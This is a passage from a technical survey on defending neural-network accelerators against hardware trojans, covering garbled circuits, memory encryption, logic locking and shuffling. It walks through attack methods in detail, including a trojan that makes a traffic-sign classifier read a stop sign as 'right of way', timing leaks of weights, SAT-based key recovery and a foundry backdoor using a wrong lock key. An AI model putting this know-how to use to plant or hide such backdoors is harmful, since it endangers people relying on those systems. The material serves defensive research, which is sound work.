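Hashemi and colleagues argue that an adversary who cannot see the function cannot insert a backdoor into its architecture or weights. The masked scores show that this holds only if the encoded numbers are also hard to change in a predictable way. Simple masks do not meet this condition, but garbled circuits with authenticity do, because the chip cannot produce a valid code for any output except the one it computed.

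### Correct answers from a chip that leaks

Integrity is also possible without secrecy. Tramèr and Boneh state that *Slalom* does not hide the weights from the GPU, which holds them all unencrypted. They also compare two earlier cryptographic systems, SafetyNets and Gazelle. SafetyNets proves to the user that the result is correct but hides neither the user's picture nor the model from the server. Gazelle hides the picture from the server but does not let the user detect a wrong result.

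A trojan can leak a model without giving a wrong answer. For instance, it could delay a correct answer by a few nanoseconds to send a 1 and return it on time to send a 0. Every result would pass the check, which covers only the value and not its timing. The attacker would need some way to measure the delays, such as a program running on the same system.

Leaking all of VGG16 would take about 14 months at 30 pictures a second and one bit per picture, assuming eight bits per weight. The last layer of the traffic-sign network has about 44,000 weights and would take a little over three hours.

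Computational integrity does not protect against inputs designed to fool the correct model. Someone who holds the weights can search for a sticker that makes the model misread a sign. The chip still runs the model correctly, so the integrity check passes even though the reading is wrong.

The checked chip can also read the picture, so it can detect a patch and withhold an answer whenever one appears. This does not violate soundness, because the result, ⊥, does not count as a wrong answer.

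### Integrity is relative to a specification

Soundness is defined by comparing the chip's answer with F(x), so F must be specified exactly, including how numbers are rounded. Tramèr and Boneh multiply each weight and input by 2⁸ and round the result to a whole number, because their check works on whole numbers. The rounded VGG16 is correct on 70.6% of test pictures, compared with 71.0% for the original, so the two networks sometimes disagree. If the car used the unrounded network as its specification, an honest chip would occasionally fail the check, and completeness would be lost.

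The verifier must also get the specification from somewhere other than the chip, such as the original weights file. If it used the weights that the traffic-sign trojan had swapped in, it would confirm the attacker's answer instead of rejecting it.

Users who do not own the model may not know what F is. The owner can then publish a commitment, which fixes the network without revealing it, and show that each answer came from that network. Tramèr and Boneh consider this step necessary for a meaningful guarantee. Without it, an owner could use one network for most customers and another for a chosen victim.

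These guarantees don't make the specification itself safe. If somebody poisoned the training data before the car's maker approved the model, F(x) for a stop sign with a patch on it may be "right of way", and the verifier would then accept that answer.

The attacker in *HAMLOCK* also alters the model before deployment, but computational integrity stops this attack even if nobody notices the change. The altered model produces the attacker's answer only when the hardware trojan is active, so a verifier that uses this model as its specification would reject the trojan's output.

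These distinctions also limit what *GuardianMPC* can guarantee. Hashemi and colleagues consider an attacker who downloads an honest network, adds a backdoor and republishes it, and they describe their framework as protection for pre-trained models. It can protect a user from a supplier who changes the network after the user has validated and agreed to it. But if the user agreed to the republished version, checks against that version will pass despite the backdoor. They exclude poisoned training data from their scope. Someone has to examine the model or control how it was trained to find a backdoor in the specification.

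### Which attacks each property stops

The table shows how each property alone affects the four things a targeted backdoor needs. Function secrecy, strictly defined, hides the model but not necessarily the picture. A chip that receives an unencrypted picture can look for the patch directly, so the table marks where the car must hide the picture too.

| Need of the backdoor | With function secrecy alone | With computational integrity alone |
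|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | The chip cannot tell which model it is running, even if the attacker has a copy | The chip may know the whole model |
| Recognising the weights or the trigger | The chip cannot locate chosen weights, and cannot see a patch if the car also hides the picture; counters and clocks still work | The chip can see the weights and the patch |
| A place to make the change | Remains, but the chip changes numbers it does not understand | Remains |
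| Acceptance of the wrong output | Remains, unless the encoding also makes changes detectable | The verifier accepts a wrong output with probability below t |

Either function secrecy or computational integrity can stop the traffic-sign trojan from producing "right of way" when triggered, and either can also stop the trojan in *HAMLOCK*. Secrecy keeps the trojans from locating the weights or neurons they need, while an integrity check rejects the altered result. Integrity is needed if a chip shifts a masked score, and secrecy is needed to prevent a chip from copying the model.

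The car needs both defences against an attacker who can switch methods. With integrity alone, a trojan can still leak the weights or withhold results when the camera sees a patched sign. If the car has only secrecy, the trojan can still corrupt results blindly, or precisely if the attacker knows the order of the scores. If the car hides the model and the picture from the chip and checks every result, the trojan can still withhold results, but not in response to what the camera sees.

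Adding a check to a secret computation can leak new information, because the chip may detect whether the car rejects its result. Suppose the car checks only the final decision, and the chip again adds 5 to the masked score for "right of way". If "stop" leads by less than 5, the decision changes and the car rejects it. If the lead is larger, the decision stays the same and the car accepts it. Either outcome reveals something about the hidden scores, and the chip can repeat the test with other numbers.

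Hashemi and colleagues describe a related attack by a dishonest garbler, who supplies correct codes for only some of the possible inputs and learns about the user's input from whether the user aborts. In the car, the verifier can prevent the leak by rejecting every altered score, whether or not the decision changes, because a rejection that is certain in advance gives the chip no information.

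## Hiding the function with garbled circuits

Andrew Yao proposed garbled circuits in the 1980s to let two people compute something together without showing each other their data. In the car, the garbler is the model owner's trusted computer and the evaluator is the untrusted accelerator.

Before garbling, software translates the network into a logic circuit whose gates each take two bits and return one. Such a circuit can do all the arithmetic in a neural network. ReLU on a 32-bit number, for example, takes about 32 AND gates. Each gate combines one bit of the number with the inverted sign bit, which turns a negative number into zero.

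### A garbled AND gate, step by step

An AND gate has two input wires, a and b, and an output wire, c, which carries 1 only if both a and b carry 1. The steps below for garbling the gate follow the textbook *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*.

1. For each wire, the garbler picks two long random strings, called labels. A₀ stands for 0 on wire a and A₁ stands for 1, and wires b and c get labels in the same way. Nothing in a label shows which bit it stands for.
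2. The garbler encrypts the four rows of the gate's truth table. When a is 1 and b is 0, the output is 0, so the garbler stores H(A₁, B₀, g) ⊕ C₀ for that row. H is a cryptographic hash function and g is the gate's number. The symbol ⊕ (XOR) compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Anyone who holds A₁ and B₀ can compute the hash, XOR it with the stored row and get C₀.
3. The garbler shuffles the rows, because their usual order would reveal the bits. Each label also carries a random pointer bit, which differs between the two labels of a wire. The pointer bits of the two input labels tell the evaluator which row to open.
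4. The chip receives one label for a and one for b, opens the row they point to and obtains one label for c.

Suppose the pointer bits are 1 for A₀, 0 for A₁, 0 for B₀ and 1 for B₁. The shuffled table is then as follows.

| Pointer bits | Contents of the row |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | C₀, encrypted with A₁ and B₀ |
| 0, 1 | C₁, encrypted with A₁ and B₁ |
| 1, 0 | C₀, encrypted with A₀ and B₀ |
| 1, 1 | C₀, encrypted with A₀ and B₁ |

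A chip that holds A₁ and B₁ opens the row marked 0, 1 and gets C₁. The label does not reveal that it stands for 1. The chip cannot open any other row, because each needs a label the chip does not have. It then uses C₁ as an input to the next gate and continues until it has one label for every output wire.

The decoding key lists both labels of each output wire and the bits they stand for.

### Oblivious transfer

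The chip needs one label for every bit of the picture. A picture of 120,000 eight-bit numbers has 960,000 bits, so at 16 bytes per label the car has to send the chip about 15 megabytes. This is simple if the trusted part of the car holds both labels for each input wire, since it can read each bit and send the matching label.

Sending the input labels is harder when the garbler and the owner of the picture do not trust each other. If the owner told the garbler which labels to send, the garbler would learn the picture. If the garbler sent both labels for every wire, the owner could decrypt rows that should stay encrypted. Oblivious transfer avoids both problems. It lets a receiver obtain one of two secrets without learning the other, and the sender does not learn which one the receiver took.

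In a simple version, the receiver creates a public key with a matching secret key and picks a second public key at random, for which it has no secret key. It sends both public keys to the sender, putting the one with the matching secret key first to get the label for 0, or second to get the label for 1. The sender encrypts the label for 0 with the first key and the label for 1 with the second, and returns both. The receiver can decrypt only the label it chose, and the sender cannot tell which one that is.

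This version is secure only if the receiver is semi-honest, because a malicious receiver could create two real key pairs and decrypt both labels. It also needs slow public-key operations for every bit. In 2003, Ishai and others found a way to extend a small batch of transfers to as many as needed. With 128-bit security, all 960,000 transfers together need only about 128 public-key operations, plus two or three hash computations per transfer.

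### Free-XOR and smaller tables

The four encrypted rows of a gate take up 64 bytes if labels are 16 bytes long. Much of the research on garbled circuits has gone into reducing this size. The biggest saving comes from free-XOR, which removes the tables of XOR gates.

The garbler picks one secret string R for the whole circuit and sets A₁ = A₀ ⊕ R on every wire. For an XOR gate, the garbler also sets C₀ = A₀ ⊕ B₀. The chip can now compute the output label by XORing the two input labels it holds:

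- A₀ ⊕ B₀ = C₀
- A₁ ⊕ B₀ = A₀ ⊕ R ⊕ B₀ = C₁
- A₀ ⊕ B₁ = A₀ ⊕ B₀ ⊕ R = C₁
- A₁ ⊕ B₁ = A₀ ⊕ R ⊕ B₀ ⊕ R = C₀

The two copies of R cancel in the last line, so the result is right in all four cases. However, security now depends on keeping R secret. A chip that obtained both labels of any wire could XOR them to get R, and could then compute both labels of every wire it had evaluated.

A technique called half-gates reduces the table for each AND gate from four rows to two, or 32 bytes. Rosulek and Roy have since found a method that needs about 24 bytes. Because AND gates still need a table, circuit designers try to use as few of them, and as many XOR gates, as possible. *HAAC* (Mo, Gopinath and Reagen, 2022) describes a chip design built around half-gates.

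### Why the chip cannot forge an answer

Suppose the circuit has a single output bit, 0 for "stop" and 1 for "right of way", with labels C₀ and C₁. The camera captures a stop sign, so the chip obtains C₀. A trojan would have to return C₁ to make the car read "right of way".

The chip has never held C₁. It started with one label per input wire, which let it open one row per gate, so it has only one label per output wire. C₁ appears in the circuit only in encrypted rows that the chip cannot open. If the encryption is sound, the trojan has to guess C₁, and its chance of success with 128-bit labels is about 1 in 2¹²⁸, or 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. If one of the 128 bits is the pointer bit, the chance is 1 in 2¹²⁷, because that bit must be the opposite of the pointer bit in the label the chip holds.

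The trusted part of the car accepts the returned string only if it matches C₀ or C₁. It therefore rejects almost any altered string, whereas the trojan that added 5 to a masked score succeeded because every masked number was valid. Tampering with a wire in the middle of the circuit also fails, because the later gates then decrypt to nonsense, which the trusted part rejects whatever the hidden values were.

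Secrecy therefore also provides a form of integrity, but only if the verifier compares the whole output label and the decoding key stays off the chip. In some protocols, the garbler reveals the meaning of each output label's last bit so that the evaluator can read the answer itself. If the car relied on that bit alone, a trojan could change the answer by flipping it.

The garbler also has to make a new circuit for every picture. If the chip ran the same garbled circuit on a stop sign and later on a right-of-way sign, it would collect both C₀ and C₁ and could return either one.

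The garbler also has to be honest. Hashemi and colleagues remove this requirement in GuardianMPC, where the evaluator opens and checks a random part of the garbled material.

The garbler must be honest, which is a serious practical burden because garbling takes more work than evaluation. With half-gates, the garbler makes four encryption calls for each AND gate and the evaluator makes two. Garbling and evaluation each take far more work than running the network unencrypted, so a trusted computer that can garble the sign classifier could run it directly instead.

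The method makes sense for the car only because garbling does not depend on the picture. The model owner's computer can garble the network in advance, so the trusted part of the car only has to select input labels and compare output labels. But somebody has to deliver and store a separate garbled network for every picture, and the scheme needs the adaptive security described earlier.

*Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009) shows how to reuse one garbled circuit. The client uses homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, to hide the labels from the untrusted worker. The client prepares the circuit once, in time proportional to its size. After that, the time to check a result depends only on the length of the output. This solves the client's problem in theory, but the worker has to evaluate a garbled circuit inside homomorphic encryption,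 which incurs the overhead of both.

### What ordinary garbling leaves visible

The chip needs the wiring between gates to evaluate a garbled circuit, so the wiring is public. The table of an AND gate looks just like that of an OR gate, but free-XOR gates have no table, which reveals their positions too.

The weights stay hidden because they enter the circuit as labels, but the architecture is exposed. Each layer of a neural network becomes a regular pattern of multipliers and adders, so anyone who has the wiring can count the layers and measure their widths. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (Cheerla, Ben Othmane and Morozov, 2025) points out this leak in garbled inference.

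A trojan with access to the wiring can find the wires that carry a particular weight, but it can't replace that weight without the right labels. It can still recognise a network with an unusual architecture and spoil only that network's results, or leak the design to a competitor.

In this ordinary case, called secure function evaluation, both parties know the function and only their inputs are secret. Private function evaluation hides the function as well. Hoang (2013), in *Foundations of Garbled Circuits*, explains that a garbling scheme needs only the privacy property to support either one. A private function evaluation protocol therefore doesn't necessarily protect the car from forged outputs, even though its name suggests the stronger guarantee.

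### Universal circuits and garbled processors

The usual way to hide a function is to turn it into data. The parties agree on a public function U that takes a description of another function f, together with an input x, and computes

U(f, x) = f(x)

The garbler garbles U, and the description of f enters as secret labels, as the weights do. This reveals to the chip how U works, but not which f it is running.

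One form of U is the universal circuit, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1976. It is a fixed arrangement of programmable gates and switches. Some of its input bits determine what each gate computes, and others set the switches that connect the gates. With the right settings, it can simulate any circuit of up to n gates, so it reveals only that upper limit to the chip.

Valiant showed that a universal circuit for functions of n gates needs a number of gates proportional to n log n. In known constructions, about three to five times n log₂ n of those gates need a table. For a function of a million gates, log₂ n is about 20, so the universal circuit needs 60 to 100 million tables, which take up 2 to 3 gigabytes at 32 bytes each. The original circuit's tables would take up at most 32 megabytes, and less if many of its gates were XOR gates, which need no table. The universal circuit loses much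 of this saving, because an XOR gate that the chip can identify would reveal part of the function.

The alternative is to garble a general-purpose processor and give it the network as a secret program. In *TinyGarble*, Songhori, Hussain and colleagues (2015) built what they believed was the first such processor that could run programs of any length. It uses MIPS I, a standard instruction set for simple processors. The model owner supplies the program as a private input, and the user supplies the data.

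Earlier tools could not do this because they wrote out every gate of the whole computation. A list of a billion gates takes about 7 gigabytes. TinyGarble instead describes a circuit with its own memory and runs it repeatedly, which is how real processors work. It can add two 1,024-bit numbers by running a one-bit adder 1,024 times. When it multiplied two such numbers, the working memory was 4,172 times smaller than with an earlier tool, and the number of gates other than XOR fell by 67%.

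Repeating a small circuit saves memory, but each cycle still needs fresh labels and tables. The garbler also has to garble the whole processor in every cycle, even if the instruction only adds two numbers, because a shorter table would reveal which instruction it was. Memory addresses are also secret, so in a simple design the circuit has to scan every memory cell to read one. The chip can still learn how many cycles the program needs, unless the model owner adds idle ones. TinyGarble assumes both parties are semi-honest.

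A universal circuit suits a computation with a fixed structure, but a garbled processor handles loops and repeated layers more naturally, and the same hardware can run any network without modification. The researchers who later built GuardianMPC chose the garbled processor.

### HWGN2, a garbled accelerator

*HWGN2* (Hashemi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) puts a garbled MIPS processor on an FPGA to run neural networks. It was designed to stop a user who owns the device from stealing the model by measuring the device's power consumption or radiation, not to stop hardware backdoors. It assumes a semi-honest attacker and a trustworthy chip. But because HWGN2 keeps both the weights and the architecture garbled on an accelerator, it is a first step towards a chip that could run a network without holding its weights or architecture in readable form.

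The model owner translates the network into MIPS instructions and garbles them on an ordinary computer. The FPGA contains only the evaluator, a modified version of Plasma, a public processor design. It receives garbled instructions, a garbled table for interpreting them and the user's garbled input. The network uses only part of the instruction set, but the owner garbles all of it because a smaller set would make it easier to guess which instructions the network needs.

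HWGN2 has two modes. In one, the chip receives a single instruction at a time, executes it and erases it before fetching the next. In the other, it receives the whole program at once. The researchers compared both modes with earlier designs on a network for recognising handwritten digits, which has 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and ten outputs. The flip-flops in the table below are an FPGA's one-bit memory cells.

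| Design | Lookup tables | Flip-flops | Time per image | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma, unprotected | 1,773 | 1,255 | not given | not given |
| GarbledCPU | 21,229 | 22,035 | 1.74 s | not given |
| RedCrypt, one arithmetic unit | 111,000 | 84,000 | 0.63 s | 5,520 MB |
| HWGN2, one instruction at a time | 1,775 | 1,278 | 3.25 s | 12.39 MB |
| HWGN2, whole program at once | 94,701 | 52,534 | 0.68 s | 619 MB |

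In its one-instruction mode, HWGN2 needs up to 62.5 times less logic and 66 times less memory than RedCrypt, an earlier design, but RedCrypt is about five times as fast. When HWGN2 receives the whole program at once, it nearly matches RedCrypt's speed but uses only 15% fewer lookup tables and 37% fewer flip-flops.

RedCrypt's hardware also garbles circuits, while HWGN2's evaluates them. GarbledCPU is a fairer comparison because, like HWGN2, it evaluates garbled circuits on a processor and hides the network's architecture. HWGN2's one-instruction mode uses about a twelfth as much logic as GarbledCPU but takes nearly twice as long.

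The small version's reduced size requires 2,346 exchanges between the garbler and the chip for each image, instead of two. On a slow connection, waiting for these exchanges could easily take longer than the 3.25 seconds the test took. A variant with one-bit weights reduces the exchanges to 1,631 and the time to 2.31 seconds, because multiplying one-bit numbers needs only a negated XOR, which a garbled circuit can compute without cryptographic operations. This variant may be slightly less accurate.

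The reported figure of 12.39 megabytes for data sent is hard to explain. The network has about 2.9 million weights. If each weight were a single bit and needed one 16-byte label, the labels alone would come to 47 megabytes, nearly four times as much. The reported figure probably leaves out material that the garbler sent in advance. The running times also leave out the garbling, which was done beforehand.

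### Testing HWGN2 for leaks

Side-channel leakage matters to a backdoor attacker as well, because the attacker in the traffic-sign example first has to extract the model from a car. Hashemi and colleagues used a standard test for such leakage. They recorded the chip's power consumption many times while it processed one fixed input, and again while it processed random inputs. If the two groups of recordings differ, the power consumption depends on the data. For each moment in the recordings, the test computes

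t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where μ is the mean of a group, s its standard deviation and n the number of recordings. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak.

The unprotected processor exceeded this limit with 10,000 recordings. HWGN2 stayed within it after two million, for both power consumption and electromagnetic radiation, in both of its modes. A variant with one-bit weights also stayed within the limit.

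The researchers ran these tests on a much smaller network, with two hidden layers of five neurons each, because recording the large one millions of times would have taken too long. They argue that the small network is representative because the chip executes one instruction after another and neural networks repeat the same operations. That is plausible, but a larger network gives an attacker more repetitions to average over. The team acknowledges that the test can miss leaks. The test also varies only the input, so it does not compare chips that run different weights or architectures.

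The test of whether HWGN2 hides the architecture used a network with three small hidden layers. The boundaries between the layers were visible in the electromagnetic signal of the unprotected processor but not in that of HWGN2, because each garbled copy of an instruction looks different. This is a visual comparison with one known attack, so a more elaborate analysis might reveal more.

A trojan can read the chip's wires directly, so passing a leakage test, which measures faint signals outside the chip, is weak evidence about what the trojan could learn. In HWGN2, two garbled copies of an instruction look different when they reach the chip, but the chip converts both into the same operation for its arithmetic unit. A trojan next to that unit might be able to see which operations run and in what order. The proofs for garbled circuits would not cover a chip that exposes this information.

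Free-XOR is another possible weak point, since HWGN2 uses a garbling tool that relies on it. Levi and Hazay demonstrated a side-channel attack on schemes with free-XOR. Hashemi and colleagues argue that this attack fails against HWGN2 because the function is private.

HWGN2 also does not provide the output check that the car needs. After each classification, the garbler sends the decoding labels to the evaluator, which decodes the answer itself, so a trojan in the evaluator could report any answer. To use the design in the car, an engineer would have to move the decoding to the trusted part and compare complete labels. Hashemi and colleagues mention a related extension for hiding the result, in which the circuit computes an authentication code for its output and masks it with a secret random input. The added overhead grows only with the number of output bits, which is small for a sign classifier.

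### What garbled inference costs

Across eight test programs, Mo and colleagues found garbled circuits to be 198,000 times slower than unencrypted computation on average. Sorting a list with a simple algorithm took more than 12 million gates, and each AND gate can require four encryptions. Their HAAC accelerator, which takes up 4.3 square millimetres of chip area, speeds up garbled computation by 589 times on average with ordinary memory. Garbled computation would still be a few hundred times slower than unencrypted computation.

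With faster memory, the same design reaches a speed-up of 2,627 times, so most of the remaining delay with ordinary memory comes from moving labels and tables, not from encryption. HAAC also computes a new encryption key for each gate. TinyGarble and HWGN2 use one fixed key, which is quicker, but Mo and colleagues cite later research showing that a fixed key weakens security. They report that changing keys adds 27.5% more work per AND gate.

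Cheerla and colleagues compared garbled circuits with homomorphic encryption on a very small neural network, with two layers and three input numbers. Both parties ran on the same machine, so the measured times include almost no network delay.

| Measure | Garbled circuit | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Time compared with unencrypted | 161 times | over 20,000 times |
| Data sent for one classification | 3.76 MiB | 151.5 MiB |
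| Peak memory | about 11 MB per party | 705 MB (client), 1,054 MB (server) |
| Rounds of communication | 7 | 1 |
| Largest deviation from the unencrypted output | 23% | 122% |

Garbled circuits did better on everything except the number of rounds. But the factor of 161 is misleading for larger networks. The unencrypted version took 0.24 milliseconds, which is long for so few multiplications, so most of that was probably fixed start-up time. The deviations come largely from simplified formulas for the non-linear functions. The garbled version computed ReLU exactly and simplified only the last function, which explains much of its advantage.

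The garbled version's advantage in data also shrinks with use. Most of the homomorphic version's 151.5 MiB is keys that the client sends once, and each further classification adds only about 1 MiB. The garbler has to send a new circuit every time, so after about 55 classifications the garbled version has sent more data in total. In the homomorphic version, however, the server that does the computation holds the weights unencrypted, so this set-up would not hide the model from a suspect chip.

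The amount of garbled material grows with the size of the network. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers in the usual way takes 64 AND gates to combine their bits, or about 2 kilobytes of tables, not counting the additions. A network with 2.9 million weights that uses each weight once therefore needs roughly 6 gigabytes per image, close to the 5.5 gigabytes reported for RedCrypt. A car that classified one sign a second with such a network would use up about 20 terabytes of garbled material in an hour.

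VGG16, with 138.4 million weights, would need at least 280 gigabytes per image, and probably much more, because most of its layers use their weights many times. A language model with a billion weights would need at least 2 terabytes for each word or part of a word it produces. These estimates are for ordinary garbling. Hiding the architecture with a universal circuit or a garbled processor adds to them.

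One-bit weights greatly reduce the computation and data required. The multiplications then need no garbled tables, and adding up the products takes about one AND gate per weight. The network with 2.9 million weights would need roughly 90 megabytes of tables per image, plus the labels for the weights.

Fully garbled inference is therefore practical today for small networks, with up to a few million weights, on tasks like recognising handwritten digits. Each image takes about a second and requires hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes of data. Larger networks are feasible if the user can wait and the parties have a fast connection. In a test that included protection against a dishonest garbler, HWGN2 took 39 seconds to run LeNet, an early image classifier, while a software system took 291 seconds.

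For larger networks, designers usually garble only the non-linear steps, such as ReLU, and handle the multiplications with other forms of encryption. Mo and colleagues note that the garbled part is still the main bottleneck.

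## Hiding the function with encryption, locking and scrambling

Garbled circuits hide the model from the chip that runs it, but their overhead is too high for large networks. Memory encryption, logic locking and shuffling add far less overhead, but they mostly protect secrets from parties other than the chip, such as the host computer or the foundry. Homomorphic encryption can also hide the model from the chip, but it is even slower than garbling.

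### Encrypted memory around a trusted chip

The separate memory that holds a network's weights is fairly easy to attack. Someone with physical access to the device can move the memory to another machine and read it, or tap the wires between the memory and the chip. An intruder can also take over the host, the main processor that sends the chip its instructions. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes an accelerator that keeps weights, inputs and results encrypted everywhere outside the chip.

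The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key and a certificate. The model owner checks the certificate, agrees on a session key with the chip and sends it the encrypted weights. The chip decrypts them, re-encrypts them with its own memory key and writes them to memory. The host still schedules the work, but no instruction makes the chip output unencrypted data. An attacker who controls the host can therefore corrupt the computation but cannot read the model.

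For each block of data P, the chip stores the ciphertext

C = P ⊕ AES_K(address ‖ version)

AES is a standard cipher, K is the memory key, and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. The cipher produces a random-looking pad, which the chip can compute while the data is still on its way from memory. The version number changes with every write because an attacker could XOR two blocks encrypted with the same pad to learn how their contents differ.

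This encryption doesn't prevent tampering. Flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, so an attacker who knows where a weight is stored can reverse its sign without reading it. GuardNN's optional integrity checks therefore add a message authentication code to each block, a short tag that only someone with the secret key can compute. The tag covers the data, the address and the version number.

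The version number guards against replay, in which an attacker puts back an old block together with its old, valid tag. General-purpose secure processors usually catch replays with a tree of hashes whose root stays on the chip, but reading the tree takes time. A neural network moves its data in a regular order, so GuardNN can work out the version numbers from a few counters.

On an FPGA prototype without integrity checks, encryption slowed four image classifiers by between 0.2% and 3.1%. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that reduces the overhead of both encryption and integrity checks. It derives several encryption pads from a single AES engine and adjusts how much data each integrity tag covers to suit the network's layers. In simulations, the design was 12.3% faster and 87.6% more energy-efficient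 than earlier protected accelerators.

### What a trojan behind the decryption engine can do

Lee and colleagues sort attackers by whether they can reach the components outside the chip, the circuits on it, or its design and manufacture. Memory encryption defends against attackers who can reach only the outside components. Hua and colleagues state that a trusted manufacturer has to design and make the accelerator, and Xuan and colleagues also assume that the chip is secure.

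They need this assumption because the multipliers work on the real weights, which a decryption engine on the chip restores before they reach the buffer. An attacker could place the traffic-sign trojan between the engine and the buffer, where the same numbers arrive from the same addresses as on an unprotected chip, so the 30 replacement weights would work just as well.

GuardNN's integrity checks would not expose the swap either, because nobody has touched the data in memory and the tags still match. The chip can also sign hashes of the weights, the input, the output and the instructions it executed, so the user can verify which model produced a result. But it hashes the weights when it imports them, before the trojan acts. The car would receive "right of way" with a valid signature naming the correct model. A dishonest manufacturer could also keep a copy of the chip's private key, pose as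 the chip and have the owner send it the weights.

Memory encryption still makes the traffic-sign attack harder, because the attacker must first extract the classifier from a car and can no longer read it from memory. Encryption does not hide the model's architecture, which GuardNN treats as public and which an observer can infer from memory accesses. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava propose disguising these accesses by shuffling data, randomising where it is stored and adding dummy reads and writes. But if the chip does the shuffling, a trojan inside it can access the true order.

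### Locking the circuit against the foundry

Logic locking is meant to keep the foundry from learning what it is manufacturing. The design house adds inputs for a secret key to the circuit. The locked circuit C(X, K) gives the same output as the original for every input X if K is the secret key, and gives wrong outputs otherwise. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the foundry receives the locked layout without the key and the design house stores the key in tamper-proof memory on each finished chip.

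The simplest lock inserts an XOR gate into a wire, with a key bit as the gate's second input. A key bit of 0 passes the signal unchanged, and a 1 inverts it. Designers also mix in XNOR gates, for which the correct key bit is 1, and use design software to blend both kinds of gate into the surrounding logic. An older name for the method is logic encryption, but *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026) avoids the term because nothing is encrypted.

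Design houses use locking mainly against piracy and against foundries that make extra chips to sell. It could also hinder trojans, since an attacker who cannot tell what a wire does will struggle to decide where to attach a trojan. How much of the model it hides depends on the chip. If the chip is built for a single network, that network is part of the circuitry, and a lock can conceal some of it. An accelerator that runs many networks receives their weights later as data, so a lock on its multipliers doesn't hide them. Once the chip has its key, all its circuits, including any trojan, work with the correct signals.

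### How attackers recover the key

A 128-bit key has far too many possible values to try one by one. In 2015, Subramanyan, Ray and Malik found a much faster method, the SAT attack. The attacker needs the locked circuit, which the foundry has, and a working chip, which anyone can buy.

1. A SAT solver, a program that finds inputs satisfying a set of logical conditions, looks for an input x on which two possible keys give different outputs.
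2. The attacker feeds x to the working chip and records the correct output F(x).
3. The solver rules out every key that gives a different output for x.
4. The attacker repeats these steps until no input separates the remaining keys. Any of them then unlocks the circuit.

After t rounds, the remaining keys are

{K : C(xᵢ, K) = F(xᵢ) for i = 1, …, t}

The answer to one query can eliminate a large share of all keys, so a long key may give little protection. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how long the attack takes and how many queries it needs, as well as the key length.

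Designers responded with locks such as SARLock and Anti-SAT, in which each wrong key corrupts the output for only one input pattern. Each query then eliminates only one wrong key, which makes the SAT attack impractically slow. But a chip with a wrong key still gives the correct output for almost every input. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning*, put the error rate at one input in 2ᵏ for a key of k bits, so a pirate could probably sell such chips anyway.

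These locks also contain a recognisable block of circuitry that attackers can find and remove. TTLock makes removal less useful by altering the original circuit so that it gives a wrong output for one secret input pattern, which the key then corrects. Attackers later learned to find traces of the secret pattern in the altered circuit. Aksoy and colleagues used one server to attack four test circuits, each locked with 128 key bits.

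| Lock | Attack | Shortest time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR and XNOR gates | SAT attack | 19 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Lookup tables set by the key | SAT attack | 23 seconds | 84 minutes |
| Anti-SAT | Analysis of the circuit's structure | 23 seconds | 7 minutes |
| TTLock | Analysis of the circuit's structure | 2.5 minutes | 6.1 hours |

The largest circuit took the longest to attack under every lock, and a whole accelerator is much larger. But designers often lock only a few blocks, and an attacker with access to the chip's built-in test features can query those blocks separately.

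Another response is to put a real cipher between the key and the lock. An earlier design did this with AES, but the key was the cipher's only variable input, so the right key always produced the same 128 output bits. Aksoy and colleagues removed the cipher, treated its 128 outputs as an ordinary key and recovered the original circuit in 3.4 to 11.4 hours. Their own design uses a smaller cipher, combines it with TTLock and hides the connections between the two in lookup tables. None of their attacks broke it within three days, although three days is a short test for a state attacker. With the smallest cipher, the lock added 1.6% to the area of the largest test circuit and 106% to that of the smallest.

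SCONE, a lock from 2025, adds m inputs to a circuit's original n, which was supposed to raise the number of input combinations from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ. Saha, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking*, point out that each added input is an XOR of original ones, so only 2ⁿ combinations can occur. When the chip computed the added inputs itself, they recovered the XOR formulas exactly in every test, including one on a small ARM processor. This removes the protection the extra inputs were meant to add, though it doesn't reveal the secret key. They propose non-linear formulas, which withstood the attacks they tried.

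### Locks on neural networks

A lock can also tie a model to certain chips. In a scheme called HPNN, a trusted part of the hardware prevents users from accessing the model's parameters. *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues, describes an attack that extracts the key piece by piece from inputs and outputs. Even if this kind of lock were never broken, it would protect the model from the chip's user but not from the chip, which has the key.

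Locking can even give the foundry a backdoor. Xu and colleagues consider a foundry that makes extra copies of a locked accelerator and activates them with a deliberately wrong key. In a lock that resists the SAT attack, a wrong key causes errors only for a narrow range of values. The foundry looks for a key that moves this range to where a neuron responds to one class of pictures. It finds the key by training it as if it were the network's only adjustable weight.

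In a simulated accelerator with one locked neuron, running a 29-layer image classifier, such a key lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points on the chosen class and by 1.7 points on the others. The attack needs no extra circuitry, so comparing the chip with its layout would not reveal it. However, the attacker has little control over which wrong answer the classifier gives. When Xu and colleagues aimed for a particular answer, its probability rose by only 1.15 percentage points on average. The trigger is also a whole class of images, so road testing would probably catch a car that misread every stop sign.

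### Shuffling pixels and weights

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2024) at the University of Southampton developed a low-overhead defence against trojans inside the chip, called shuffle and substitution, in *Tamper resistant design of convolutional neural network hardware accelerator*. Many triggers depend on a particular value in a particular place. The defence reorders the image's pixels, substitutes values and rearranges the bits within each weight, so the expected pattern rarely reaches the trojan.

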